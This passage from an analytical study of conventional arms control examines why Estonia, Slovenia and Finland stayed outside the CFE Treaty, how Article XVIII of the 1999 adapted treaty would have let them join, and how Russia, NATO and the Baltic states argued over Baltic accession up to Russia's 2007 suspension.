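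Russia invoked the promises in early 2003, when Polish newspapers reported that the United States might move bases from Germany to Poland. The Russian foreign ministry listed commitments that it said ruled this out. It stressed a NATO statement of December 1998, which Poland had joined, that the alliance would rely on reinforcement rather than "additional permanent stationing of substantial ground or air combat forces".

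### What Russia promised in return

Poland had been reluctant to lower its ceilings. According to Dunay and Zellner, it agreed only after Belarus dropped a plan to raise its own ceilings by 20 percent and Russia declared that it did not want to station more forces in Kaliningrad and Pskov.

In its statement in the Final Act, Russia promises "due restraint" in the region that includes these two areas. It says that in the present situation it has "no reasons, plans or intentions" to station substantial additional combat forces there permanently, but it reserves the right to send reinforcements, including temporary deployments, if necessary.

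The statement contains no numbers, whereas the Central European ones specify exact ceilings. Pskov at least had a separate limit of 600 armoured combat vehicles from 1996. Lachowski estimates that Russia was entitled to keep some 15,000 heavy ground weapons in Kaliningrad and had about 2,000 there. Russia could have added several hundred tanks and argued that the increase was not "substantial", and the other members would have had no agreed figure to cite in response.

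Poland had some protection against this, because its promised freeze depended on restraint by its neighbours. In its statement, Poland named Russian force levels in Kaliningrad and the territorial ceilings of Belarus. If Russia had built up its forces in Kaliningrad, Poland could have declared itself free to raise its ceilings again.

The Baltic states neighbour these two regions and had at least as much interest in Russia's pledge as Poland did, but they had no equivalent protection. Russia gave the pledge in return for commitments by other States Parties. The Baltic states had made no such commitments, so they could not threaten to withdraw them. They also had nothing comparable to offer, because they had no territorial ceilings to freeze or set equal to national ones. The methods that reassured Russia about Poland in 1999 were therefore unavailable for Estonia in 2004, unless Estonia first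 joined the treaty.

Bulgaria and Romania made no such statements in 1999, but the flank rules placed similar restrictions on them. Their territorial ceilings equalled their national ones and could rise only if another flank country lowered its own. They could temporarily exceed those ceilings by only 153 tanks, a third of the number Poland could receive. Slovakia had made the same promises as the other Central European countries five years before it entered NATO. All three covered countries that joined in 2004 had therefore negotiated their limits beforehand.

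### Slovenia and the Balkan entrants

Slovenia joined NATO on the same day as the Baltic states and had the same status under the treaty. But in 2002 Lachowski thought Russia was unlikely to object even to Slovenia's terms for joining the adapted treaty, because Slovenia was so far from Russia.

Slovenia's location supports his view, since NATO would have gained little by hiding equipment there. The country lies between Italy and Hungary, both States Parties. Tanks massed in Slovenia could have moved towards Russia only through other countries, and the most direct route led into Hungary, where the treaty's limits and notifications applied. They would also have been further from Russia than tanks in eastern Hungary or Poland, where the treaty already allowed temporary deployments.

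Some of the Balkan states that joined NATO later were subject to arms limits under another agreement. In 1996, after the war in Bosnia, Croatia, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), and Bosnia and Herzegovina with its two constituent entities signed the Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control, usually called the Florence Agreement. It required them to reduce and limit the same five kinds of weapon as the CFE Treaty. Lachowski describes it as the only arrangement below the European level to require such reductions and limits.

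Croatia had accepted limits on its own army under the Florence Agreement long before it joined NATO in 2009, and Montenegro had come under the agreement as part of Yugoslavia. But the agreement was meant to keep the peace between countries that had just fought one another, and it limited only the weapons of its parties, which did not include the United States. In the terms of the adapted treaty, Croatia had something like a national ceiling but nothing like a territorial one, so American tanks stationed in Croatia would not have counted toward the agreement's limits.

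Albania and Macedonia, now North Macedonia, had not signed the Florence Agreement either, and Lachowski placed them in a "no-arms-control limbo". Slovenia was also outside the agreement, although it had been part of Yugoslavia. No treaty limited even these three countries' own heavy weapons, yet their absence caused little argument. Slovenia and the other Balkan entrants are far from Russia.

### Why Finland and Sweden kept out

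Finland and Sweden were neutral during the Cold War, so they belonged to neither of the groups that negotiated the 1990 treaty. They later had their own reasons for staying outside it. Both planned to defend themselves by calling up reservists, who would collect their weapons from many small depots across the country whose locations had to be kept secret from an enemy.

The treaty's yearly reports, which gave the coordinates of each site, would have disclosed this. Such reports revealed little of military value about Germany, whose tanks stood in large, well-known barracks, but they would have given Russia a list of places to attack in Finland on the first day of a war. Finland could have reorganised its mobilisation system to stop relying on secrecy, but the government worried about the cost. The adapted treaty made the problem worse by increasing the number of inspections.

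An early proposal might have brought both countries under limits. In 1992 the European governments began to discuss merging the CFE Treaty with the Vienna Document. Zellner and Dunay report that in March 1993 Russia proposed replacing the existing agreements with a single system of national ceilings. This system could have covered the Baltic states too, but it had no regional limits and so would have removed the flank restrictions on Russian forces near Estonia and Finland. The proposal failed, and according to Lachowski, the neutral countries were reluctant to go beyond further measures for exchanging information and building confidence.

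Finland benefited from limits on Russian forces that it did not have to match, much as Estonia and Latvia did, and its government welcomed the restrictions on Russian equipment in the north-west. Although Finland was outside the treaty, an arrangement made with Russia in 2000 let each country make one extra visit a year to check the other's military information, and Finland could make its visit in the Leningrad Military District. One extra visit a year could not replace the treaty's inspections, but the arrangement did not require Finland to reveal its depots.

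By 2002, Sweden had less reason to keep its secrets because it was storing less equipment at fewer sites and no longer regarded a massive attack as likely. Lachowski expected both countries to reconsider their position if the Baltic states joined the adapted treaty.

### Which gaps caused trouble

The treaty's text treated Estonia, Slovenia and Finland alike, so Russia's different reactions to them must have had another cause. Slovenia was in NATO but far from Russia. Finland had a long border with Russia but, until 2023, no allies entitled to deploy forces there. In 2002 Lachowski discussed Finland's absence from the treaty as a choice for Finland to make, while describing repeated Russian demands that the Baltic states accept limits. Only the Baltic states both bordered Russia and belonged to NATO, so a large allied force could deploy there, close to Russia, without being declared.

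A NATO member's border with Russia was less troublesome when treaty limits applied, as they did to Norway, a member since 1949. The adapted treaty allowed no more than 170 tanks on Norwegian territory, plus 153 in a temporary deployment. Russia might dislike having a NATO neighbour, but it could calculate the largest force that the treaty would allow there. It could not do this for Estonia, because the treaty set no limits on forces there.

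The size of the local army seems to have mattered much less. Latvia reported three tanks at the beginning of 2002. Russian officers who worried about Latvia were thinking of American or German tanks that might arrive later, so Latvia could not settle the argument by pointing out how few tanks it had.

There are too few cases for this explanation to be conclusive. Slovenia and Estonia differed in their history with Moscow as well as their distance from it, and Russia had political reasons for opposing Baltic membership of NATO that were unrelated to conventional forces. Finland provides a partial check, because its border stayed the same and it was outside the treaty both before and after it joined NATO in April 2023. Joining meant that allied forces could be based there, and Russia cited Finland's accession when it left the treaty that November.

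## How could an outside state join under the 1999 adapted treaty?

If the adapted treaty had entered into force, Estonia, Slovenia or Finland could have applied to join it. The 1990 treaty was negotiated between two blocs and had no procedure for new members, so in 1999 the signatories rewrote Article XVIII to let other European states join. The new article specifies who may apply and who decides. It leaves almost all the terms of membership to negotiation, including how many tanks the new member may have.

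### The steps in Article XVIII

An applicant must belong to the OSCE, and its land must lie in Europe between the Atlantic and the Urals. It can apply whether or not it belongs to NATO. Dunay counts 25 eligible states, which is every OSCE member that was outside the treaty. But four of these (Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) are in Central Asia, beyond the treaty's geographic limits, so at most 21 could have applied, including very small states such as Monaco.

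The applicant begins by sending a written request to the Netherlands, the treaty's Depositary. Under the OSCE text, the applicant must list in the request the types of weapon it has and make the first proposal for its national and territorial ceilings, along with any subceilings, such as a lower limit for active units. It may add any other information it considers relevant.

The Netherlands forwards the request to all the members, who must start discussing it in the Joint Consultative Group within 21 days. The applicant may revise its figures during the talks, and any member may ask it for more information. The applicant may attend only if the members invite it. They take every decision on a request by consensus, so a single member could exclude Estonia, for example, from talks on the size of its own army.

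The members must consider each request individually and "in an expeditious manner", but the article sets no deadline. Applications from the three Baltic states would formally be separate cases, so the members could admit Lithuania while still arguing about Latvia.

If the talks succeed, the members and the applicant put the terms into an Agreement on Accession. The Joint Consultative Group can only recommend this agreement, and every member must then confirm its approval. Article XVIII does not specify how a member approves, so each government could follow its own procedure. The applicant must ratify under its constitution. It then deposits with the Netherlands a document acknowledging the agreed terms, and becomes a State Party 10 days later.

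Two other articles leave details to the Agreement on Accession. If the new member has more equipment than its national ceilings allow, the agreement specifies how much it must eliminate and by when. It also specifies how many armoured infantry fighting vehicles the new member's internal security forces may have without counting them towards its limits. Existing members may exempt up to the highest of three figures: the number these forces had in November 1990, 5 percent of the national ceiling for armoured combat vehicles, or 100. That rule would have been generous to a small country, since one with a ceiling of 200 armoured combat vehicles could have had another 100 infantry fighting vehicles outside the count.

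### What Estonia might have asked for

Klaus Bolving made the most detailed proposal for Baltic ceilings in *Baltic CFE Membership*, a 2001 study for the Danish Institute of International Affairs. He meant his figures, which Lachowski reproduces, to represent "sufficiency", or enough equipment for each country's defence. In each pair, the first number is the national ceiling and the second is the territorial ceiling.

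| Category | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 150 / 200 | 150 / 200 | 200 / 250 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 200 / 250 | 200 / 250 | 250 / 300 |
| Artillery | 325 / 400 | 325 / 400 | 400 / 500 |
| Combat aircraft | 30 / 40 | 30 / 40 | 50 / 60 |
| Attack helicopters | 25 / 30 | 25 / 30 | 25 / 30 |

The territorial figures for aircraft and helicopters go beyond what the adapted treaty requires, which is territorial ceilings only for ground weapons. Estonia could have offered these limits voluntarily, but no existing member had accepted them.

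The proposed ceilings for ground weapons were low by the treaty's standards, but not unusually so. Norway's national ceiling was 170 tanks, and Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia could each have 220. Estonia's artillery ceiling would have been less modest, at 325 pieces compared with 285 for each of the three Caucasus countries.

The ceilings were far above what the Baltic states had. Lachowski's table of holdings lists no tanks for Estonia, and only 23 armoured combat vehicles and 18 artillery pieces. Estonia would have had no equipment to eliminate on joining, and it could have acquired 150 tanks without breaking the treaty. Lachowski assumed that after accession the NATO allies would start to fill the Baltic states' allowances.

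If the members accepted Bolving's figures for Estonia, the number of foreign weapons that could be stationed there permanently would depend on how many weapons Estonia itself kept, because the territorial ceiling covers both.

| Ground equipment in Estonia | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent foreign equipment, if Estonia fills its national ceiling | 50 | 50 | 75 |
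| Permanent foreign equipment, if Estonia keeps only what Lachowski lists | 200 | 227 | 382 |
| Most on Estonian territory with a basic temporary deployment | 353 | 491 | 540 |
| Most on Estonian territory with an exceptional temporary deployment | 659 | 973 | 820 |

The last two rows include Estonian equipment. They add the treaty's allowances for temporary deployments (153 tanks in the basic case and 459 in the exceptional one) to the territorial ceilings.

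An American force the size of one basic deployment (153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces) would nearly fit within Estonia's territorial ceilings on a permanent basis. With Estonia's own equipment included, the total would be 153 tanks and 158 artillery pieces, both well within the ceilings, and 264 armoured combat vehicles, which is 14 too many. The United States could send 14 fewer vehicles, or Estonia could declare a temporary deployment and accept the additional reports and inspections that come with it.

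Estonia could thus still host an American brigade under the treaty, so joining would restrict it less than it might seem to. Outside the treaty, it could host any number of American tanks, subject only to the notifications and visits that the Vienna Document requires. If it joined, the tanks would count towards the American national ceiling, and Russia would also get the treaty's more detailed reports and inspection rights. In return, Estonia would gain the same rights over Russian forces and a seat in the body that had changed the limits in Pskov without it.

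Bolving's article *The Adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (*Baltic Defence Review*, 2000) discusses the Baltic governments' fear that Russia might treat room for foreign tanks under their territorial ceilings as legal access for its own troops. Bolving notes that the adapted treaty guards against this by requiring the host's explicit consent in advance, unless the United Nations Security Council authorises the deployment. Without that authorisation, only countries that Estonia had invited could use the room under its ceiling.

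### Where would the new allowances come from?

Article XVIII does not specify whether an applicant's ceilings add to the existing total or other members must reduce theirs to make room. An existing member can raise its ceiling only if others lower theirs, so the sum of the national ceilings (35,574 tanks for the 30 signatories) can fall but not rise.

Read literally, this rule does not apply to Estonia's first ceiling. It governs a "State Party" that wants to "increase" a ceiling, and an applicant is not yet a State Party and has no ceiling to increase. On this reading, Bolving's figures would add 500 Baltic tanks to the total, bringing it to 36,074.

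A member that wanted compensating cuts could appeal to the preamble, which commits the members to an overall level of forces "lower than heretofore". The argument is weak, because 36,074 tanks is still well below the 40,000 the two groups could have under the 1990 treaty. Accession could raise the total on paper, but it would also tighten the limits on existing members. American or German tanks in Estonia, the sort that worried Russia, would begin to count towards their owners' ceilings.

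Lachowski nevertheless expected Russia to insist that NATO's combined limits should not rise. NATO could have met this demand by lowering other members' ceilings, without scrapping any weapons. Bolving's national ceilings for the three Baltic states total 500 tanks, 650 armoured combat vehicles and 1,050 artillery pieces. On 1999 figures, the 22 NATO members covered by the treaty after 2004 would have had at least 2,556 tanks, 6,557 armoured combat vehicles and 3,126 artillery pieces fewer than their new ceilings allowed. But the unused allowances belonged to individual governments, and each would have had to agree to give up its share.

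An applicant also had a reason to request high ceilings on entry, even if it did not expect to buy the tanks for ten years, because raising the ceilings later would be difficult. After joining, Estonia would need a donor like any other member, and even then it could add no more than 40 tanks to either ceiling in each five-year period unless every member agreed. But a high opening request would give Russia more to object to.

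### Would Estonia have to join the flank?

Article XVIII also left open whether the flank restrictions would apply to a state that joined. A flank country may exceed its territorial ceiling by only 153 tanks, even in exceptional circumstances. Under Bolving's ceilings, this limit would have lowered the maximum number of tanks in Estonia at one time from 659 to 353.

The adapted treaty has no general definition that would settle whether Estonia belongs to the flank. It applies the flank restrictions through numbered footnotes to the table of territorial ceilings. Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Romania, Greece, Turkey, Moldova and the three Caucasian republics have flank footnotes, as do parts of Russia and Ukraine. Poland and Germany have a different footnote, which allows the exceptional deployment. Estonia is not in the table, so the Agreement on Accession would have to give it one footnote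 or the other.

If the agreement gave Estonia neither, the general article on temporary deployments would apply, which allows the larger excess of 459 tanks "unless otherwise set forth" in the table. Estonia would therefore start with the looser rule, and a member that wanted the stricter rule would have to secure it in the negotiations.

Russia could make a reasonable case for the stricter rule. Estonia borders the Leningrad Military District, where Russia had to observe a flank limit, and Norway, on the district's northern border, had accepted flank status. Russia also had a practical reason for concern, because during an exceptional deployment Estonia could have had more than twice as many tanks on its territory as the 320 Russian tanks that Lachowski lists for the whole Leningrad district in 2002.

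The Baltic states could answer that the 1990 treaty had put them in the larger zone around Central Europe, not in the flank. Latvia's case was stronger than Estonia's because the only part of Russia that Latvia borders is Pskov, which the members had removed from the flank in 1996. If Latvia joined the flank, it would face tighter restrictions on reinforcements than the Russian region across its border.

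A flank country may raise its territorial ceiling only if another flank country lowers its own. This rule would have been less of a burden for Estonia, because Turkey was in the flank and could have lowered its ceiling of 2,795 tanks by the 40 that Estonia might want.

### How much could one objection achieve?

Any of the 30 members could stop an application without giving a reason, either by refusing to agree in the Joint Consultative Group or by withholding approval of the finished agreement. Bolving calls the procedure "very vague" and attributes this largely to the United States, which insisted on leaving out political preconditions. He writes that Russia and Germany had wanted a more detailed and legally binding procedure.

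The American approach helped the Baltic states by keeping out of the treaty any requirement that they join before entering NATO or accept a particular kind of ceiling. But a more detailed procedure might also have included a deadline or a list of acceptable grounds for objecting. Without these, a member could say it welcomed Estonia in principle while disputing its artillery ceiling for years.

Bolving thought the preamble offered some protection because it refers to the members' right "to be or not to be a party to treaties of alliance". He concluded that no member could legally obstruct a Baltic application solely because the applicant was in NATO or hoped to join it, but he admitted that the text does not make clear whether this principle covers future members. Even if it does, the protection is slight, because a government that opposed Estonia's alliance could give Estonia's tanks as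 its reason for objecting, and nobody could prove that this was a pretext.

In Bolving's view a veto was still fair, because a major power forced to accept unsatisfactory terms might leave the treaty. Both Russia and NATO members could have reason to use one. Bolving imagines the Baltic states asking for high ceilings for their security, which NATO members might support and Russia reject. He also imagines them asking for ceilings so low that NATO would find it difficult to defend them, in which case he expects the alliance to object. An applicant that proposed very low ceilings to please Russia could therefore lose its allies' votes.

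As a precedent for a single country blocking an applicant, Dunay cites Turkey, which kept the Republic of Cyprus out of the Open Skies Treaty. But he argues that a veto under the adapted treaty would be harder to justify, because a rejected applicant would remain free of the treaty's limits on its forces. The more a member worries about another country's army, the more it should want that country to join. Dunay therefore expected the members to argue more over the conditions of entry than over whether to admit an applicant.

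This argument applies especially to Russia and Estonia. Russia wanted Estonia to have a ceiling, but if it vetoed a limit of 200 tanks as too high, Estonia would still have no limit at all. Estonia also had to agree to the terms, so it could withdraw its application if Russia demanded too much.

The argument is limited because it assumes that Estonia could comfortably stay out. Estonia wanted information about Pskov, and its allies might have wanted a settlement with Russia badly enough to press Estonia to accept poor terms. Russia could also use delay to seek concessions on other subjects, and its veto was more useful for this than for keeping Estonia out permanently.

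The first Baltic state to join would have gained a vote on the terms for the other two. It could also have blocked any future amendment like the one that raised the limit in Pskov, or any large increase in Russia's ceilings.

### Lachowski's three scenarios

When Lachowski wrote in December 2002, a month after NATO had invited the three Baltic states to join, Russia had not published a detailed position on their accession to the treaty. He therefore used informal signals and Russia's past conduct to sketch a "hard-line", an "optimistic" and a "moderate" outcome.

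In the hard-line scenario, Russia threatens countermeasures unless the Baltic states join the treaty before they enter NATO. It also demands that their forces be frozen or cut so deeply that the three countries are practically demilitarised. They would have to accept a special zone with tighter restrictions than any other member faces, including Russia, and promise not to build the infrastructure that large allied forces would need. Further limits, for example on aircraft, would apply near Russia's borders. NATO would have to strengthen its March 1997 political promise not to station substantial forces in new member states, perhaps by making it legally binding.

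Article XVIII has no rule about the order in which a country joins NATO and the treaty, so it does not support the demand about timing. The other demands would have been possible if everyone had agreed to them. The adapted treaty sets no minimum for a ceiling, and Iceland's ceilings are all zero. Russia and Ukraine already had special limits on parts of their territory, so a Baltic zone would not have been a new kind of rule. A regional limit on aircraft would have been new. Limits on infrastructure would also have been new, because the treaty's limits apply to weapons, not to airfields or empty barracks.

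A freeze alone would also not have kept NATO's tanks out. Even if Estonia's territorial ceiling for tanks were zero, the general rule would still allow an exceptional deployment of 459, so Russia would have needed a separate ban on temporary deployments. Lachowski considered the hard-line outcome unrealistic, though he thought Russian negotiators might open with it. His assessment seems right, since each NATO member could veto the agreement too, and they had little reason to accept a country as an ally and then agree not to reinforce it.

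In the optimistic scenario, Russia would accept the treaty as written, along with the political promises of 1999 adjusted to the Baltic situation. This would reflect the change in President Vladimir Putin's policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included dropping the idea that the former Soviet area was closed to NATO. Lachowski thought this scenario unlikely even if the Baltic states joined early as a gesture of goodwill.

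Article XVIII already provides everything this scenario needs, but Estonia might not have received everything in Bolving's proposal. If Estonia had set its territorial ceiling equal to its national one, as Poland and its neighbours promised to do in 1999, it would have lost the extra allowance for 50 foreign tanks. Estonia had no tanks of its own, so the loss would have been small at first.

Lachowski preferred the moderate scenario. Russia would let the Baltic states join the treaty after they joined NATO, or at almost the same time, once NATO had repeated its promise to keep deployments in new member states modest. The Baltic ceilings would be close to the lowest among the existing members, as Bolving proposed, with territorial ceilings above the national ones to leave room for reinforcements. NATO would fit the new allowances within its existing total. The Baltic states could build military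 infrastructure, but would be open about it.

Most of this would fit easily into an Agreement on Accession. NATO's total is an exception, because the adapted treaty has no ceiling for the alliance as a whole. The allies would have to cut their national ceilings separately, which the treaty lets any member do on its own. Openness about infrastructure would also need a new provision, or a political promise outside the treaty.

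The harder part of the moderate scenario concerns Russia and Belarus. Lachowski suggests that Estonia and Latvia, at least, might join the flank, but only if Russia and Belarus accepted similar restrictions in the areas next to the Baltic states. He also wants the members to reconsider Kaliningrad, where Russia was allowed to keep far more equipment than it had there. Article XVIII provides for agreement on an applicant's terms of entry, but does not clearly provide for changing existing members' obligations. Russia could lower its overall ceiling at any time, but that would not limit how much of its remaining equipment it kept in Kaliningrad. A binding limit there would probably have required a treaty amendment, which would have needed separate approval. Another political promise like the one Russia made in 1999 would have been quicker, but Russia's restrictions, unlike Estonia's, would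 not have been legally binding.

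## What did Russia object to, and how did NATO and the Baltic states answer?

In 2002 Russia asked Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to accept limits on weapons before they joined NATO. In July 2007 Russia gave their absence from the CFE Treaty as one of six reasons for suspending its own participation. NATO and the Baltic governments had a good legal answer to the 2002 request, but a weaker answer to the worry behind it that only NATO's own restraint limited the forces on that part of Russia's border.

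### The "legal black hole"

According to Lachowski, until 2001 Russia described Baltic membership as a line that NATO could not cross without grave consequences. SIPRI noted that by January 2002 Russia appeared not to object, provided that the three states first joined the CFE Treaty.

Russia raised the matter in the Joint Consultative Group that July. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Raises CFE, Nuclear Concerns over NATO Expansion* (2002) quotes a Foreign Ministry statement that some of the countries NATO planned to invite were outside the treaty's restrictions, so Russia wanted the members to use the treaty's mechanisms to preserve the balance of forces. In remarks that Lachowski quotes, Vladislav Chernov, Russia's chief delegate to the group, said on 29 July that it was necessary to urge the three states to join the adapted treaty. He said they should show restraint in accumulating weapons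 and hosting foreign troops until it entered into force.

On a visit to Finland on 18 July, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said that enlargement might "cause a deterioration of the security environment in the Baltic Sea area", The Baltic Times reported. Lachowski quotes him as saying the same day that Russia would react differently if new airfields and large-scale training followed, especially "if military planes start flying 200 km away from St Petersburg".

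Ivanov travelled to Lithuania at the end of the month. *Russia gives its blessing on NATO* (Tracevskis, 2002) reports that Ivanov told journalists there that Lithuania could decide for itself which organisations to join. But he warned that "a black legal hole" might appear, where nothing restricted the alliance's forces and equipment. He also said that Russia would not respond by building up its forces in Kaliningrad.

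He repeated the point through the autumn. On 18 October he called the planned enlargement "a mistake" but said his concrete concern was the treaty, according to The Baltic Times' *Russia wants troops treaty before NATO* (2002). When NATO issued its invitations in November, he said Russia was "absolutely calm". On 9 December he told a press conference that his only concern about enlargement as defence minister was that none of the three states had signed the treaty. Interfax's *Russia holds consultations on admission of Baltic states to NATO* quotes him as wanting no "legal black holes" to the north-west.

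In September an unnamed Russian Defence Ministry official claimed that some Baltic leaders were ready to host tactical nuclear weapons, which the CFE Treaty does not cover. Lithuania's defence minister, Linas Linkevicius, called such fears "completely ungrounded". In November the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Alexander Yakovenko, named Baltic accession as a key question for Russia and also raised the rights of Russian "compatriots" in the three countries. In an interview that Dunay quotes, he said that by enlarging, NATO was taking on part of the responsibility for solving these problems.

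### From Munich to the suspension

Russia's criticism grew harsher as enlargement approached. On 7 February 2004 Ivanov told a security conference in Munich that admitting four countries outside the treaty would make the treaty's limits "imperfect, rather ineffective, and removed from reality". Arms Control Today's *Russia, NATO at Loggerheads Over Military Bases* reports that he warned the treaty could be scrapped and compared it with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States had left in 2002.

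Ivanov also said that in five years Russia had removed 700 pieces of equipment from its side of the border, in Kaliningrad, Pskov and the Leningrad Military District, according to *Russia* (2004), a report by the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Once the new members joined NATO, he said, "this situation will change drastically". The threat was vague, but it went beyond his assurance about Kaliningrad in 2002. Interfax's *NATO ventures into zone of Russia's vital interests* also quotes him as saying that a weaker system of arms control would not be "an irreparable loss".

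He questioned the purpose of new NATO facilities. He accepted that bases in Bulgaria and Romania might support operations in the Middle East, but asked where the alliance would fight terrorism from Poland and the Baltic states. He proposed that Russian personnel with suitable technical equipment permanently monitor the new sites.

The seven countries joined on 29 March, and four NATO fighters began patrolling Baltic airspace from a base at Siauliai in Lithuania. NATO called this "routine policing". In a speech in Washington on 6 April, Ivanov called Russia's view of the enlargement "calm, but negative" and said that Russia had "no illusions" about why the aircraft were there. Arms Control Today's *NATO Expands, Russia Grumbles* reports that NATO's secretary general, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, told Putin two days later that neither old nor new members had "any intention to station significant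 numbers of troops on their territories". Putin said he wanted good relations, but he and Ivanov warned that a build-up of NATO infrastructure near the border would influence Russian defence policy.

When Russia ratified the adapted treaty that summer, it repeated its concern about the Baltic states, but it now directed more of its complaints at the NATO governments that had not ratified. In July 2006 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told a parliamentary panel that the treaty "may die of natural causes" if those governments continued to wait, according to RIA Novosti's *Russian FM urges West to ratify adapted CFE treaty* (2006). In his February 2007 *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy*, Putin complained that NATO was moving forces up to Russia's borders while Russia went on observing the treaty.

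The Kremlin published its reasons for the suspension with Putin's decree that July. Three of them concerned the two groups of the 1990 treaty:

- Six former Warsaw Pact countries had joined NATO without changing groups.
- NATO's members together exceeded the limits for a single group.
- Planned American deployments in Bulgaria and Romania would make the excess worse.

Two more of Russia's objections concerned promises made at the Istanbul summit in 1999. The Kremlin said that several states had failed to ratify the adapted treaty promptly, and that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had failed to adjust their territorial ceilings. The remaining objection was that the Baltic states were outside the treaty. The Kremlin said this left an area with no restrictions on anyone's conventional forces and made it harder for Russia to keep its own promise of restraint in the north-west.

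### Unlimited forces near St Petersburg

The legal gap was real, because the treaty neither limited allied forces in Estonia nor let Russia inspect them. NATO did not dispute this and replied by describing what it intended to do.

However, some of what Ivanov complained about would have been lawful even if the Baltic states had joined. He spoke of airfields, training and aircraft, but the adapted treaty has territorial ceilings only for ground weapons and does not limit airfields. The first four fighters at Siauliai were Belgian. If Lithuania had belonged to the adapted treaty, they would have counted only towards Belgium's national ceiling of 209 combat aircraft. The United States could have based hundreds of aircraft there on the same terms. Dunay reports that Russian experts saw the weak limits on aviation as the adapted treaty's main defect. He explains that aircraft have no regional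 limits because they move too fast for such limits to mean much.

Russia's claim was militarily weak in 2004. Dunay writes that Russia was so much stronger than each of the Baltic states that the balance of forces alone gave no reason for arms control. He thinks Russian officials knew this and therefore made the treaty part of a wider political settlement. In April 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said the total number of American troops in Europe would fall.

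The claim was more reasonable as a worry about the future. Russia's National Security Concept of 1997 described powerful groups of forces near its territory as a potential military danger even if the countries they belonged to had no aggressive intentions. The passage appears in Russian in Royce's *История российской дипломатической оппозиции расширению НАТО на Прибалтику, Украину и Грузию*, a history of Russian diplomatic opposition to NATO's enlargement. Military planners in most countries reason this way. De Hoop Scheffer could describe only the intentions of the governments of 2004, which later governments might not share.

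Poland and Lithuania had a similar worry about Kaliningrad, which lies between them. Russia had about 2,000 heavy ground weapons there but was entitled to some 15,000. Lachowski points out that the adapted treaty did not reduce this allowance, and that the other members could not officially challenge any Russian force within it. Russia was therefore asking its neighbours to accept tight limits while keeping the right to increase its own forces there several times over.

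Each side compared what the other was legally allowed to have with what it actually had itself. Russia pointed to the forces NATO could send to Estonia, and wanted credit for removing equipment from Kaliningrad. NATO's members wanted credit for having almost nothing in the Baltic states, and could point to how much Russia was allowed to have in Kaliningrad.

The Baltic states had the better case on equipment actually present, since they reported fewer than 200 heavy ground weapons between them in 2002. But they had no legal limits, while Russia had a ceiling, though a very high one of 15,000, so Russia had the better case on that point. Russia also had to report its weapons in Kaliningrad every year and admit inspectors to count them. The size of Russia's allowance was a good reason to ask it for something in return for Baltic limits, but it did not show that such limits were unnecessary.

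### Joining a treaty that was not in force

Russia's demand that the Baltic states join the treaty before joining NATO was much harder to defend, because they had no legal way to do so at the time. In Lithuania, according to Tracevskis, Ivanov urged the government to sign the 1990 treaty, which has no procedure for new members. The adapted treaty has one, but it could not be used until all 30 signatories had ratified, and at the end of 2002 only Belarus had completed ratification. Linkevicius told RFE/RL (2002) that new members "technically" could not join even if they wanted to.

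Russia itself was partly preventing the Baltic states from signing. Aleksandr Pikaev of the Carnegie Moscow Center, a research institute, told RFE/RL that the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, was refusing to ratify until the Baltic states agreed to sign. But the Baltic states could not sign until Russia and the other members had ratified.

The demand would also have given Russia influence over when NATO enlarged. Every member of the treaty must approve an applicant's terms, so if Estonia had needed to join the treaty first, Russia could have kept it out of NATO by disputing its tank ceiling. Lachowski reports that the Baltic governments saw the demand as an attempt to discourage the West from supporting their NATO membership. Their suspicion was reasonable because the demand would have had that effect, whatever Russia's motives were.

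NATO refused to link enlargement to the treaty. The US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said in Warsaw on 25 September 2002 that he saw no linkage between the two and knew of no NATO country that did. An unnamed NATO official said the Russians "were politely rebuffed" at the meeting.

The legal answer did not address Chernov's other request, for restraint until the adapted treaty entered into force. The Baltic states could have met that request without an accession clause. Estonia, for example, could have announced a ceiling for its own and foreign tanks at any time, as Poland did in its political statement of 1999. Dunay thought future applicants should decide in advance how much equipment they meant to have when they joined, and said it would be important to know how their national and territorial ceilings would relate to each other. The Baltic statements that he and Lachowski quote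 contain no such figures. The Baltic states had a tactical reason to withhold them, because a ceiling announced in 2002 would have become the starting point for later Russian demands.

Of the three governments, Lithuania's did most to reassure Russia. President Valdas Adamkus told the Istanbul summit in 1999 that his country was considering joining the treaty if the terms suited its national interests. In September 2002 he told the United Nations that Lithuania would seek to join once the adapted treaty was in force and open to all European democracies. Dunay attributes Lithuania's approach to its small Russian minority and its delicate position between Kaliningrad and the Russian and Belarusian mainland. But that November the foreign minister, Antanas Valionis, again made joining depend on national interests. Raimundas Lopata, who directed a Lithuanian institute of foreign relations, told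 RFE/RL that Lithuania would join to strengthen its own security and not "only because Moscow wants it to".

Estonia was more guarded. Prime Minister Siim Kallas told a NATO meeting in the spring of 2002 that Estonia intended to join after the treaty opened, but would need to consult its allies about the practical aspects. By the end of July, with Russia pressing for an early decision, Foreign Ministry official Harri Tiido said only that Estonia was "seriously considering" accession and would decide "first and foremost from national interests" when the time came.

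Latvia's position was less clear. Dunay puts it closer to Estonia's and says that Latvia coordinated closely with the United States and tried not to commit itself too early. Yet in August 2002 its prime minister, Andris Berzins, said that as a NATO member Latvia "shall simply be obliged to join this treaty". No Lithuanian or Estonian official had gone that far, and NATO membership creates no such obligation. A few weeks later the foreign minister, Indulis Berzins, said more cautiously that Latvia had never refused to accede. Yakovenko welcomed even this as a "new constructive position" and hoped that Latvia would soon act on it.

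Dunay considers these differences merely tactical. By April 2004 all three Baltic governments had promised to apply once the adapted treaty entered into force, Arms Control Today reported. The NATO-Russia Council had endorsed this approach in November 2002, when it welcomed the intention of countries outside the treaty to request accession "upon its entry into force". At their Istanbul summit in June 2004, the allies repeated their support and said again that they would ratify the adapted treaty only after Russia had carried out its commitments on Georgia and Moldova, so the date of any Baltic application depended on a dispute that did not involve the Baltic states.

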